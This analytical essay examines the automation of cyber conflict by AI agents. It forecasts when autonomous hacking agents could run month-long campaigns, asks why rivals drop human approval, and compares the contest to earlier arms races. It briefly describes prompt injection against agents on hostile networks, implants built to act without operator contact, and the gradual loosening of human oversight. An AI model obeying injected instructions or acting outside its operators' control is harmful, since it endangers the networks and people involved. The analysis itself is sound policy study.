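The researchers set the target at one month of expert work, or about 192 hours, at 50% reliability. They calculated the time to reach it twice because a HACCA would need two sets of skills. They used software tasks to estimate when it could run its own infrastructure. GPT-5.2 had a horizon of 6 hours 34 minutes on those tasks in December 2025, so reaching 192 hours takes 4.9 doublings, or about 34 months at seven months each. They used AISI's cyber tasks for the hacking itself. The horizon on those tasks was only 1 hour 20 minutes in mid-2025, so reaching the target requires 7.2 doublings at eight months each.

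Newer measurements put both doubling times much lower. AISI's figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks is not quite comparable, because it measures success at 80% instead of 50%. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026) that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. Putting the newer figures into the same formula brings the dates forward considerably:

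| Starting point | Doubling time | One month of expert work reached |
|---|---|---|
| Software, 6 h 34 min in December 2025 | 7 months (original estimate) | Late 2028 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 8 months (original estimate) | Spring 2030 |
| Cyber, 1 h 20 min in mid-2025 | 4.7 months (AISI) | Spring 2028 |
| Software, 27 h in November 2026 | 3.6 months (METR) | Autumn 2027 |

The choice of target has a fairly small effect on the forecast. If a HACCA needed a time horizon of six months instead of one, reaching it would take only 2.6 more doublings, or about nine months at METR's rate.

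The dates in the last column come from a simple calculation and are not very reliable. AISI's tasks have become too easy to measure the newest models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the curve from there to a month is a guess. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) for each task. Without the limit, the models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

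Reliability is a bigger problem. GPT-5.2's time horizon falls from 6 hours 34 minutes at a 50% success rate to 55 minutes at 80%. An agent solving a puzzle can try again, but an intruder who trips an alarm may lose the whole operation. An agent that succeeded at each step 80% of the time would complete a ten-step campaign about 11% of the time if no step allowed a second attempt.

The tasks also leave out some of the abilities that would distinguish a HACCA. They are self-contained exercises with no opponent changing the defenses partway through, so they don't test whether an agent can revise its strategy as the victim responds. Nor do they test whether it can coordinate many copies of itself. A system that needs all these skills can't be built until the slowest to develop is ready, and the doubling time for hacking puzzles is little help in identifying which skill that is.

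Some of the omissions suggest earlier dates. The token limit understates what the models can do, and a six-month campaign does not necessarily contain six months of work, since spies who have planted a back door may spend most of that time waiting. The original dates are probably too late, but the newer calculation doesn't justify replacing them with autumn 2027. How much a group needs full autonomy also matters. GTG-1002 got inside several organisations with models far weaker than today's because people chose the targets and caught the mistakes.

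### What runs without a person in defence

Defenders have automated the search for flaws more than any other task, and large software makers now fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. People still need to review the patches, because automatic checks let some faulty ones through in the AI Cyber Challenge. Models can also look for mistakes in how an organisation has set up its systems. They helped AISI find mistakes on its own research platform, including one in the cloud settings that would have let an intruder impersonate other users.

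Detection has long been partly automatic, with software raising alerts on its own, but AI models still fairly often fail to judge which alerts are real. SecurityBrief US reports on a benchmark from the security company Simbian that gives models real monitoring data, with details of the setting changed so that they cannot rely on memory, and scores their answers against what actually happened. Frontier models fell well short of working as stand-alone defenders. Simbian sells AI-run security, so it benefits if customers believe that a model alone is not enough, but its finding fits the official view in Britain. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, has argued that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on and that defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers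 can.

Containment is hard to automate partly because a wrong action can do harm. For decades, antivirus programs have quarantined files without human approval, and in 2010 a faulty update made McAfee's program treat a core Windows file as a virus, which caused customers' computers to restart repeatedly. An agent that can disconnect servers and lock accounts could do much more damage with the same kind of mistake, which is a good reason to keep requiring a person's approval for containment even when an agent has done all the analysis.

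Anthropic's response to GTG-1002 was roughly divided between Claude and human staff. After the campaign's sustained activity eventually triggered detection, investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the enormous amount of data the campaign had produced. Staff warned the victims and dealt with the authorities, and the company banned accounts as it identified them. Anthropic took ten days to map the full extent of the campaign, while the attackers' use of Claude had taken them from a first scan to a working foothold in one to four hours.

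## Why do rivals hand decisions to machines?

Speed is the most obvious reason rivals hand decisions to machines. A defender that needs days to investigate what attackers did in hours is tempted to let an agent act first and have people review its actions later.

### What an hour's wait costs

Consider an illustrative case. An intruder holds one machine on a company's network, and the number it holds doubles every ten minutes. The defender's software notices at once and drafts an order to cut the machine off, but the engineer on duty takes an hour to approve it. If the delay is D minutes and the doubling time is d minutes, then at the moment of approval

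machines held = 2^(D/d)

With a delay of an hour (D = 60) and a doubling time of ten minutes (d = 10), the intruder holds 64 machines, and the order is out of date because it lists only the first. The intruder would hold 8 machines after half an hour and 4,096 after two hours, while an agent that acted within a minute would still find just one. If AI cut the doubling time to five minutes, the defender would have to approve the order within 30 minutes to keep the loss at 64.

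Real intruders are slower than this on average, but a few are much faster. Security companies measure breakout time, the time between an intruder's first access and their move to another machine. CrowdStrike (2026) reports that criminal groups took an average of 29 minutes in 2025, down from about 48 the year before, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest, another security company, found an average of 34 minutes and a fastest time of four minutes among its customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

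Breakout time covers only the first move, so it is not a doubling time. If every captured machine did yield another after 29 minutes, the intruder would hold about four machines after an hour. At four minutes per move it would hold more than 32,000, which is more than most organisations own. Intruders don't have to spread like this to do harm, though. In one of CrowdStrike's cases, data theft began within four minutes of the first access, and hardly any human approval process would have been quick enough. On the other hand, an engineer who reliably answered within ten minutes would beat the average intruder, so the averages are as good an argument for staffing the night shift as for automation. (Both companies sell tools for responding to intrusions quickly.)

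### Too few people and too many targets

Skilled operators are scarce, and a long conflict can exhaust them. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, on Russian cyber operations in Ukraine. Within weeks of the invasion, Russia had used up its initial technical resources, and its operators turned to cruder, more opportunistic attacks.

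US Cyber Command, which runs the American military's cyber operations, carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expects to exceed that in 2026 (Nextgov, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said an AI agent could finish in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank was describing his own programme, but even a much smaller gain would be hard to turn down.

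Defenders were overstretched before language models arrived. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations*, a review article, describes the 2019 Locked Shields exercise, in which 24 teams each defended a simulated country's infrastructure for two days. They had to keep services running while writing threat reports and answering legal and media questions. The Swedish team used more than twenty chat channels.

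Agents can also make the shortage worse, because each one produces decisions that somebody must approve. If a hundred agents each need one approval an hour and each approval takes five minutes, more than eight people would be busy without a break. As exploits become cheaper, attackers can pursue more targets at once and the queue grows. The same article describes Auto Exploit, a prototype by two Israeli researchers that used public notices and patches to produce exploits for 14 vulnerabilities. Many took 15 to 30 minutes and cost about a dollar each. Dotterrer and colleagues write that checking every action cancels the benefit of automation, while checking too rarely lets errors build up unnoticed, and they see no settled answer.

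### Links that fail or give an agent away

A software agent can get a person's approval only if it can reach that person. *Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* describes a battlefield where networked devices will far outnumber the people available to oversee them, and where movement and enemy action keep breaking the connections. If an agent on a vehicle's computer needs approval from headquarters to remove malicious software, it has to leave that software in place while the link is down.

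Attackers may choose to operate without a link to their malware, since the link can give them away. Just Security describes "agentic implants", small AI models or supporting programs that sit on a victim's machine and make decisions there. Such an implant could read the victim's files and send back only the useful ones, instead of risking one large transfer. Limiting contact makes an implant harder to find, but it also makes it harder for the operators to stop it.

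### Fear that the rival has already automated

Dotterrer and colleagues, who work for the US Army, write that defenders face growing pressure to deploy AI agents despite the agents' unresolved weaknesses, because opponents face no comparable constraints. They don't show how Chinese or Russian services approve operations, and a Chinese officer could make the same claim about the United States.

A simple game shows when such a belief matters. Two sides each choose whether to wait for human approval or let their agents act automatically. The scores are invented, and higher is better.

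| | B waits for approval | B acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits for approval** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A acts automatically** | A 6, B 0 | A 3, B 3 |

This version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by automating, whatever the other does. If B waits, A gets 6 by automating and 5 by waiting. If B automates, A gets 3 by automating and 0 by waiting, because a slow side loses badly to a fast one. Both therefore automate and get 3 each, although they would have got 5 each if both had waited.

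These scores assume that agents never make costly mistakes. Suppose instead that automating costs a side c points on average, through its own agents' errors and whatever follows from them. With c = 2, the scores become:

| | B waits for approval | B acts automatically |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits for approval** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A acts automatically** | A 4, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A now does better by waiting if B waits (5 against 4), and by automating if B automates (1 against 0). Each side would wait if it were sure that the other would. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. If A believes that B will wait with probability p, A can expect

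waiting: 5p

automating: (6 − c)p + (3 − c)(1 − p) = 3p + 3 − c

so waiting is better when p > (3 − c)/2. At c = 2, A has to be more than 50% confident that B will wait. If c is above 3, waiting is better whatever B does, and if c is below 1, no amount of confidence is enough.

Assurance and verification work by raising p. In the assurance game, an inspection that raised A's confidence from 30% to 80% would make waiting A's best choice, worth 4.0 points against 3.4 for automating. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same inspection would not change A's choice, because A gains by automating even when certain that B is waiting. Inspections could still help there if they led to a penalty for automating, or if both sides faced the same choice repeatedly and could punish each other later. A large enough penalty has the same effect as a higher c.

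### Why automating can be costly

The most direct drawback of handing decisions to AI agents is that they are unreliable. They make mistakes, and they are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an opponent hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a file on the network it has just entered. Language models receive commands and data as one stream and cannot reliably separate them. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which researchers broke through 12 recently published defences, with success rates above 90%. Newer models have reduced the rate to about 1% in a developer's own tests, but an agent on a hostile network reads a lot of hostile text. If 100 attempts each had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would succeed.

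States also worry about exposing secret access. Once a defender sees an exploit in use, the software's maker can patch the flaw everywhere, and the attacker may lose access to other networks it entered the same way. Dotterrer and colleagues point out that no current benchmark measures whether an agent can judge when a secret tool is worth revealing, or weigh a result against the risk of being identified. Exposure matters less to a criminal group that uses freely available tools against familiar flaws. Some states will also accept the risk. GTG-1002, for example, ran its campaign through an American company's service and was caught.

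Escalation is another reason for caution. A Just Security article argues that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely caused a serious crisis, partly because human operators calibrated the operations and could pause, redirect or abort them. A commander who gives up those options relies on an AI agent to recognise when attacking a target could start a war.

Legal responsibility is harder to assign when no person chose the target. The law of armed conflict requires an attacker to distinguish military targets from civilian ones and to weigh the expected harm, and it assumes that a person does the weighing. But Dotterrer and colleagues cite research suggesting that agents can sometimes comply without a person in the loop, and might avoid errors people make under stress. Private companies that attack hackers would also face claims for damages. The Congressional Research Service's *The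 Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) lists liability protection and insurance among the open questions about allowing such attacks. A presidential memorandum of August 2026 has since set up a programme for companies to carry them out under government control.

### What states have said and done

The White House's Cyber Strategy for America, published on 6 March 2026, promises rapid adoption of agentic AI to "securely scale network defense and disruption", as quoted by Just Security. Disruption means interfering with an opponent's systems, so the promise covers attack as well as defence. But the strategy is a statement of intent, and the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the promised action plan had come out with it. The service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* quotes a Defense Department information centre that knew of no official guidance specifically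 on agentic AI.

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks, including the most secret ones. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) names the companies as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX, Reflection and Oracle. The stated purpose is to combine data and support soldiers' decisions, so the agreements are poor evidence of autonomous attacks, although the same models could assist with such attacks.

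Anthropic was missing from the list because the administration had tried to ban it from government work. Even so, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic spying agency, was using Anthropic's Mythos model. It was unclear how the NSA was using it, but most other organisations with access were looking for flaws in their own systems. In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. Two people familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran, according to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026). *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026) relays the same report and adds that nobody has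 established whether the NSA uses Mythos in live operations.

The evidence of what the Army wants is clearer. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that Army Cyber Command sent to possible contractors for a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE. The command wants agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently. In its answers to the contractors' questions, the command describes the programme as mainly offensive. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Army had picked a bid by 20 October.

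Eubank said in the same month that all of the command's work with agents still had a human in the loop. Military staff watch the agents perform routine tasks, and a governance board decides which ones an agent may do unsupervised. The command already has 17 "agentic mission elements" and a team of agents for testing its defences, but Eubank said no agent may yet accept risk on its own, according to AFCEA, a US military technology association.

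Ceder reports that the teams of agents check in with the human team daily, but an agent that can do six months' work in two days can do a great deal between check-ins. If people do not approve each action, they are at best "on the loop" rather than "in the loop". The board's method also tends to reduce supervision over time, since every task an agent performs well becomes a candidate for less oversight.

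Cyber Command has taken a firmer public position. Its chief AI officer, Brig. Gen. Reid Novotny, said, "We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool", in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). The command received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is using some of it to build systems that let operators switch between models, including Chinese ones. It plans to use AI for both attack and defence. Novotny thinks existing military rules are enough to protect hospitals and schools.

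Public information about China comes mainly from its targets and from companies. Anthropic has described GTG-1002, and Taiwan announced an attack in August 2026 that it called the first of its kind. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* reports that Taiwan suspected groups linked to China. The Israeli AI company Dream claimed that agents handled the attack from reconnaissance to data theft, then moved on to the government's technology suppliers. According to CrowdStrike, Russia's Fancy Bear group has used LAMEHUG, malware that uses a language model to automate reconnaissance and document collection. Britain's planned Cyber Shield might also act without human intervention, but in defence. None of these cases shows which decisions Chinese or Russian commanders are willing to leave to an agent.

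### Automatic retaliation

The idea of striking back without human approval is older than today's language models. In August 2014 *Wired* published an interview with Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor who had leaked the agency's documents a year earlier. He described a planned NSA programme called MonsterMind, which would look for signs of a foreign cyberattack in internet traffic, block the attack and automatically fire back at its source. He objected that attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers, so the programme might hit a hospital in a country that had nothing to do with the attack. The account depends on Snowden's word and does not establish that the NSA ever used the programme.

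Retaliation is less suited to automation than containment. If a defensive agent wrongly disconnects a server, the owner can reconnect it, but a mistaken counterattack damages somebody else's system and may look like an unprovoked attack. *AI-Enabled Cyberspace Operations* notes that machine learning can speed up attribution, which means identifying who was behind an attack, but warns that relying on it in a fast-moving crisis risks blaming the wrong party.

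Speed also matters less in retaliation than in defence. Disconnecting an intruder a minute sooner can save machines, but a faster counterattack saves none unless it stops the intrusion. A programme of automatic retaliation might discourage attacks, but not if it is kept secret.

### Which version fits cyber conflict?

The answer depends on what the agents do. When a side uses them to patch its own software or disconnect its own machines, c can be small, and its rivals are no less safe. That side faces no dilemma and only has to judge whether the agent is good enough. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, expects agents that find and patch flaws without human oversight to become more standard, according to Defense One (2026).

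U.S. commanders say they keep people involved in attacks, as they would if c were high, even though Army researchers believe that opponents do not hold back. If the commanders share that belief, their p is close to zero, and waiting makes sense only if c is above 3. Secret practice may differ from these public statements. As agents become more reliable, c should fall, but not to zero, because even a flawless attack can reveal a secret exploit or provoke a response. Attacks between states are therefore likely to fit the assurance game better than the prisoner's dilemma, at least for some time.

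In an assurance game, each side will hold back if it can verify that the other is doing the same, but restraint is hard to verify in software. A requirement for human approval is a setting in a program on a secret network. A rival can't see it, and its owner could remove it minutes after an inspection. Anthropic used the pace of GTG-1002's requests to infer how much the group had automated, but such evidence appears only once an attack is under way.

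Criminals make restraint harder, because they have less to lose from exposure and will not promise to delay automation. A government defending itself against them has good reason to automate its response, and a foreign observer may be unable to tell whether the same agents could also attack. Rival states could therefore both automate, as in the prisoner's dilemma, even if each would have kept an agreement to wait. Their best chance of reaching such an agreement is while agents are still unreliable, because neither side then gives up much by waiting.

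## How does this competition resemble earlier arms races?

States faced much the same choice over battleships and nuclear missiles, and trading firms still face it over the speed of their computers. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, describes an arms race as a lasting rivalry between two hostile powers that makes them compete to acquire military capability. Past races have slowed for different reasons, few of which apply easily to software.

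### The security dilemma

An arms race can happen even if neither side wants a war. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. This is rare inside a country, because someone who puts bars on their windows worries only burglars. But the large navy Britain needed to protect its shipping could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended.

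Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage, and if only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. The memorandum recommended building and never mentioned the possibility that neither side would.

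According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether states can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous, since attacking is the best protection | A dilemma, but both sides can be fairly secure |
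| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but attacks are possible, usually with some warning | Safest |

In cyber conflict, offence and defence are mostly hard to tell apart, because an exploit written to test a defence also works as a weapon. Buchanan (2017), in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, argues that two states that mean each other no harm will still often break into each other's networks. A targeted cyberattack takes long preparation inside the victim's systems, so a state that wants the option of attacking has to get in early. States also break in to defend themselves. Buchanan describes how the NSA gained access to computers that Chinese operators were using for intrusions, and learned who their past victims and future targets were. A state that finds such an intruder cannot tell why it is there, and an intruder with enough access to watch the machines usually has enough to wipe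 them.

If AI agents could cut preparation from months to hours, states would have less reason to break into networks years ahead of a possible war. But they would also get less warning of an attack, and an agent sent to spy could switch to sabotage as soon as its instructions changed.

### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker, served in an ambulance unit during the First World War and began to describe the causes of war in equations. He wrote x and y for the two sides' levels of arms:

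dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. Each rate has three parts:

- ky and lx are the reactions to the rival's arms. Before 1914, for example, Britain aimed to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.
- −ax and −by are the drag from a side's own arms, which Richardson attributed to fatigue and expense.
- g and h are grievances, which make a side arm even if its rival has nothing. They are negative when a side is content.

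Whether the race settles depends on how the two sides react to a small increase. Suppose the first side permanently adds one unit of arms. The second side adds arms until the extra drag cancels the extra reaction, which happens at l/b units. The first side then adds k/a units for each of those, or kl/ab in total. If kl/ab is below one, each round of reactions is smaller than the last and the race dies down, whereas above one the rounds grow.

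*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of lecture notes, derives the rule formally. Both levels stand still when ax = ky + g and by = lx + h, which gives

x₀ = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

y₀ = (lg + ah)/(ab − kl)

Let X and Y be the distances from these levels. The grievances then cancel out, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. Eliminating Y gives

d²X/dt² + (a + b)dX/dt + (ab − kl)X = 0

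The solutions combine terms of the form e^(λt), where λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. The two real roots of this equation add up to −(a + b) and multiply to ab − kl. If ab is greater than kl, both roots are negative and the distance shrinks toward zero. If ab is less than kl, one root is positive and the distance grows exponentially.

Take two identical sides with a = b = 1 and g = h = 1, both starting with no arms. With k = l = 0.5, ab is 1 and kl is 0.25, so the race settles, at (1 + 0.5)/(1 − 0.25) = 2 units each. With k = l = 1.2, kl is 1.44 and the race never settles:

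| Time | Arms on each side, k = l = 0.5 | Arms on each side, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 2.00 | 268 |

A runaway race does not require hostility. If k and l stay at 1.2 but both sides are content (g = h = −1), the standstill level becomes 5 each. Their arms shrink if both start at 4, but grow without limit if both start at 6. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions is defensiveness of this kind.

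In this model, speed alone does not destabilise the race. If agents made both sides do everything ten times faster, ab and kl would both become a hundred times larger, and a stable race would still settle, but sooner. Automation can destabilise the race if it speeds up reactions more than restraint, or if it makes arms so cheap that the drag falls. In the stable example, cutting a and b from 1 to 0.4 would be enough, since ab would fall to 0.16 while kl stayed at 0.25.

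An extra rival can also make a race unstable. As Smith points out, three countries may fail to settle even though any two of them alone would. Suppose the drag is 1 and each country reacts to each rival with strength 0.6. Two countries settle because 0.6 is less than the drag. With three, each country reacts to two rivals, and the combined strength of 1.2 exceeds the drag. Cyber conflict has far more than three parties.

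Richardson tested the equations on the combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, which rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances had the same coefficients, which implies that the total should grow in proportion to its distance from some fixed level. The best fit put that level at about £195 million. Spending above it was roughly £4 million in 1909 and more than doubled each year, to £10 million, £20 million, £44 million and £94 million over the next four years.

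The fit is striking, but it comes from fitting two numbers to only four data points. Smith adds that exponential growth could equally come from pressures inside each country, such as a powerful arms industry, or from both sides reacting to a third. Later researchers found little evidence of stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like a better case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down around the time both became nuclear powers.

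Richardson said that his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Governments sometimes do stop to think, which may be why the equations have described their behavior poorly. They would better describe an AI agent instructed to answer every hostile move with a stronger one.

### Models in which AI capability grows

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who both work in the US Federal Reserve system, use the same family of equations to model attackers and defenders who use AI. They focus mainly on attacks that would do irreversible damage to finance. In their model, C is the attackers' AI capability and P is the prevention the defender has built up. Prevention means removing or hardening whatever an attacker could use to cause a catastrophe, for instance by revoking a credential or deleting a destructive tool.

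dC/dt = C(μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = v − ξC

Attackers' capability grows at rate μ and decays at rate δ. Prevention leaves attackers less to exploit, which slows the growth by an amount that depends on θ. The defender adds prevention at a fixed rate v, and attackers uncover new dangers at rate ξ per unit of capability.

Both quantities stop changing at C = v/ξ and P = ln(μ/δ)/θ, but almost any disturbance moves the race away from that equilibrium. The attackers' capability shrinks on one side of a dividing line, while on the other side prevention runs out and capability grows without limit. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's invented examples, μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, v = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, so the equilibrium is at C = 0.6 and P = 1.61. A race starting at C = 0.3 and P = 2.5 would be contained, but in one starting at C = 1 and P = 1, capability would grow without limit.

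The runaway depends heavily on v staying fixed. A real defender who saw attackers improving would probably work harder. If the rate of prevention rose by more than ξ for each extra unit of C, P would always increase and every race would end in containment. Nobody in the model makes decisions during the race, and Nagaraj and Lee say that the defender's capability is among the things they don't treat as evolving. So although they present the model as a race between two sides with AI, only the attackers' AI improves.

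Nagaraj and Lee also compare prevention with detection, which a defender has to keep paying for. If attackers' capability grows at rate G and the defender discounts future costs at rate r, the total cost of keeping pace is proportional to 1/(r − G). That cost grows without bound as G approaches r, whereas deleting a dangerous tool costs the same however fast attackers improve. They conclude that faster AI progress strengthens the case for prevention.

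This conclusion assumes that a unit of detection always costs the same. If AI made it cheaper at rate f, the total would be proportional to 1/(r + f − G), which would stay finite if f equaled G. The original formula also holds only if G is smaller than r. If task length is a fair measure of capability, AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber tasks means nearly sixfold growth a year, far above any ordinary discount rate. Removing dangerous options is still sensible, but the model is weak evidence that detection must fail.

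Under different assumptions, the race settles. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) models an attacker and a defender who each choose how much AI to deploy, given its cost and what they stand to gain or lose from a break-in. The attacker's AI strengthens attacks and also makes the defender's AI less effective. Under Bono's conditions, the two sides reach the same balance wherever they start. One sufficient condition is that defences do not lose effectiveness too quickly as attackers' AI improves. Both sides can still end up spending heavily.

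In Bono's model, each side adjusts to the other, but capability does not build up by itself. Nagaraj and Lee assume that it does. Neither side of this disagreement is based on data from real attacks, so we cannot use it to predict which way cyber conflict will go. To find out, researchers would need to measure whether defenders speed up when attackers improve, and by how much.

### The Anglo-German naval race

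Past races are better evidence because their outcomes are known. Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900 committed it to building a fleet that would challenge Britain's. In 1906 Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier designs obsolete. Sandhaus explains in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that this wiped out Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening. A new AI model can similarly erase a lead, including its own developer's.

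Britain responded by building more ships. When war broke out, it had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service or under construction, against Germany's 26, according to *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, an article in the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. The two governments had tried to negotiate, and the British war secretary, Richard Haldane, visited Berlin in February 1912. But neither would accept an agreement that put it at a disadvantage, and Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, could block any compromise his chancellor proposed.

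Budget pressure and the growth of the Russian army did more than diplomacy to end the Anglo-German naval race. Military Wiki dates its end to 1912, when the German chancellor wanted better relations with Britain and Russia's growing army forced Germany to spend more on its own. 1914-1918-online notes that German naval leaders still struggled to admit defeat until 1914. In Richardson's terms, the drag had outweighed the reaction, but only at sea. Army budgets kept growing, and the end of the naval race did not prevent war.

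People directed the battleship race throughout, whatever mistakes they made. Battleships took years to build, so governments could reconsider with every budget, whereas an organisation can take just an afternoon to switch its AI agents from asking permission to acting alone.

### The nuclear race

Nuclear missiles cut the time for a decision from years to minutes. A missile launched from the Soviet Union could reach the United States in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner. Both countries feared losing their missiles on the ground, so both prepared for launch on warning, which means firing after sensors report an attack but before the warheads land.

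Cold War warning systems sometimes reported attacks that weren't happening. In November 1979, American computers showed a massive Soviet attack because somebody had fed a training exercise into the live system. Officers checked other sensors and found nothing. In September 1983, Soviet satellites registered sunlight on clouds as the launch of five American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five. Both times people had a few minutes to ask whether the warning made sense, which they would not have if a defensive agent acted within a second.

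The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand". Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite it as a precedent for automating launch decisions, but former Soviet officers have described it as only partly automatic. The leadership could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the high command, a few officers in a deep bunker gained the authority to launch. A leader who trusted Perimeter had less reason to fire on a doubtful warning, since retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed. Automation can therefore give people more or less time to decide, depending on what they automate.

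Missile submarines reduced the pressure in a similar way. Land-based missiles could destroy the rival's missiles in their silos, so each side had to worry about how many the other had. Submarine missiles were little use against other submarines, which are hard to find. Jervis argued that each side could therefore build as many as it liked without the other needing to respond. In Richardson's equations, k and l would fall towards zero.

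In practice they did not fall that far. Jervis foresaw one reason: leaders might want to match the rival's numbers to impress other countries, even without a military need. The Soviet stockpile kept growing until the mid-1980s. After Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, treaties brought large cuts in weapons that satellites and inspectors could count. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, uses Gorbachev's policies as a case study in reassurance. He argues that a state can prove its peaceful motives without endangering itself only if offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither kind has the advantage. Cyber tools rarely meet the first condition.

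### The speed race in electronic trading

Trading firms have already automated a contest that is too fast for people. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied two investments that track the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One trades in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moves in one city, the first firm whose order reaches the other can buy or sell at the old price and make an almost certain profit.

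In 2005 such an opportunity typically lasted 97 thousandths of a second. By 2011 competition had made firms faster and cut this to 7 thousandths, although the typical profit had barely changed. One company spent about $300 million on a straighter cable between Chicago and New York, which cut a signal's round trip from 16 thousandths of a second to 13. Microwave links were soon faster than the cable.

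Budish, Cramton and Shim attribute the arms race in high-frequency trading to the rule that exchanges process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive, so a firm that is first by even the smallest margin wins the trade. They proposed collecting orders and matching them together at short intervals, perhaps ten times a second. Firms would then compete mainly on price, and a lead of a thousandth of a second would seldom matter.

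Most exchanges kept the old rule, though a few have added small delays. The American exchange IEX, for example, holds incoming orders for 350 millionths of a second. The race has slowed because the speed of light limits how much faster signals can travel between cities, but firms still compete to cut tiny delays from their equipment.

Automated trading is the closest of the three cases to automated cyber conflict. A firm that waits for a person to approve each trade loses to faster competitors, so no firm can slow down alone. People no longer control individual trades, but they still control the business because they choose the strategies and set the limits. Unlike hackers, traders work through an exchange that can change the rules for every competitor at once and halt or cancel trades when something goes wrong.

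### How cyber weapons differ

Britain and Germany could count each other's battleships, but Britain still ordered eight in 1909 instead of four because it feared that Germany was secretly speeding up its building. The German acceleration never came. An exploit is much easier to hide than a battleship, and Rendall and colleagues point out that AI itself is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Richardson's model assumes that each side reacts to the weapons its rival has, but in cyber conflict each side has to rely on estimates. If both intelligence services prefer to err on the high side, the two sides can keep arming in response to weapons that do not exist.

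States also use cyber weapons constantly. Most battleships spent the First World War waiting, and nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas US Cyber Command carries out thousands of missions a year. Frequent use gives rivals some evidence of each other's abilities, but it also removes the clear line between arming and fighting that diplomats could still rely on in 1912.

Using a cyber weapon can let others obtain it. The NSA had kept an exploit for Microsoft Windows, called EternalBlue, for years before a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Within three months, attackers had used it to help spread WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging cyberattacks on record, which Western governments attributed to North Korea and Russia respectively. Unlike a stolen battleship plan, which would have saved a rival some design work, a stolen exploit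 is already a usable weapon.

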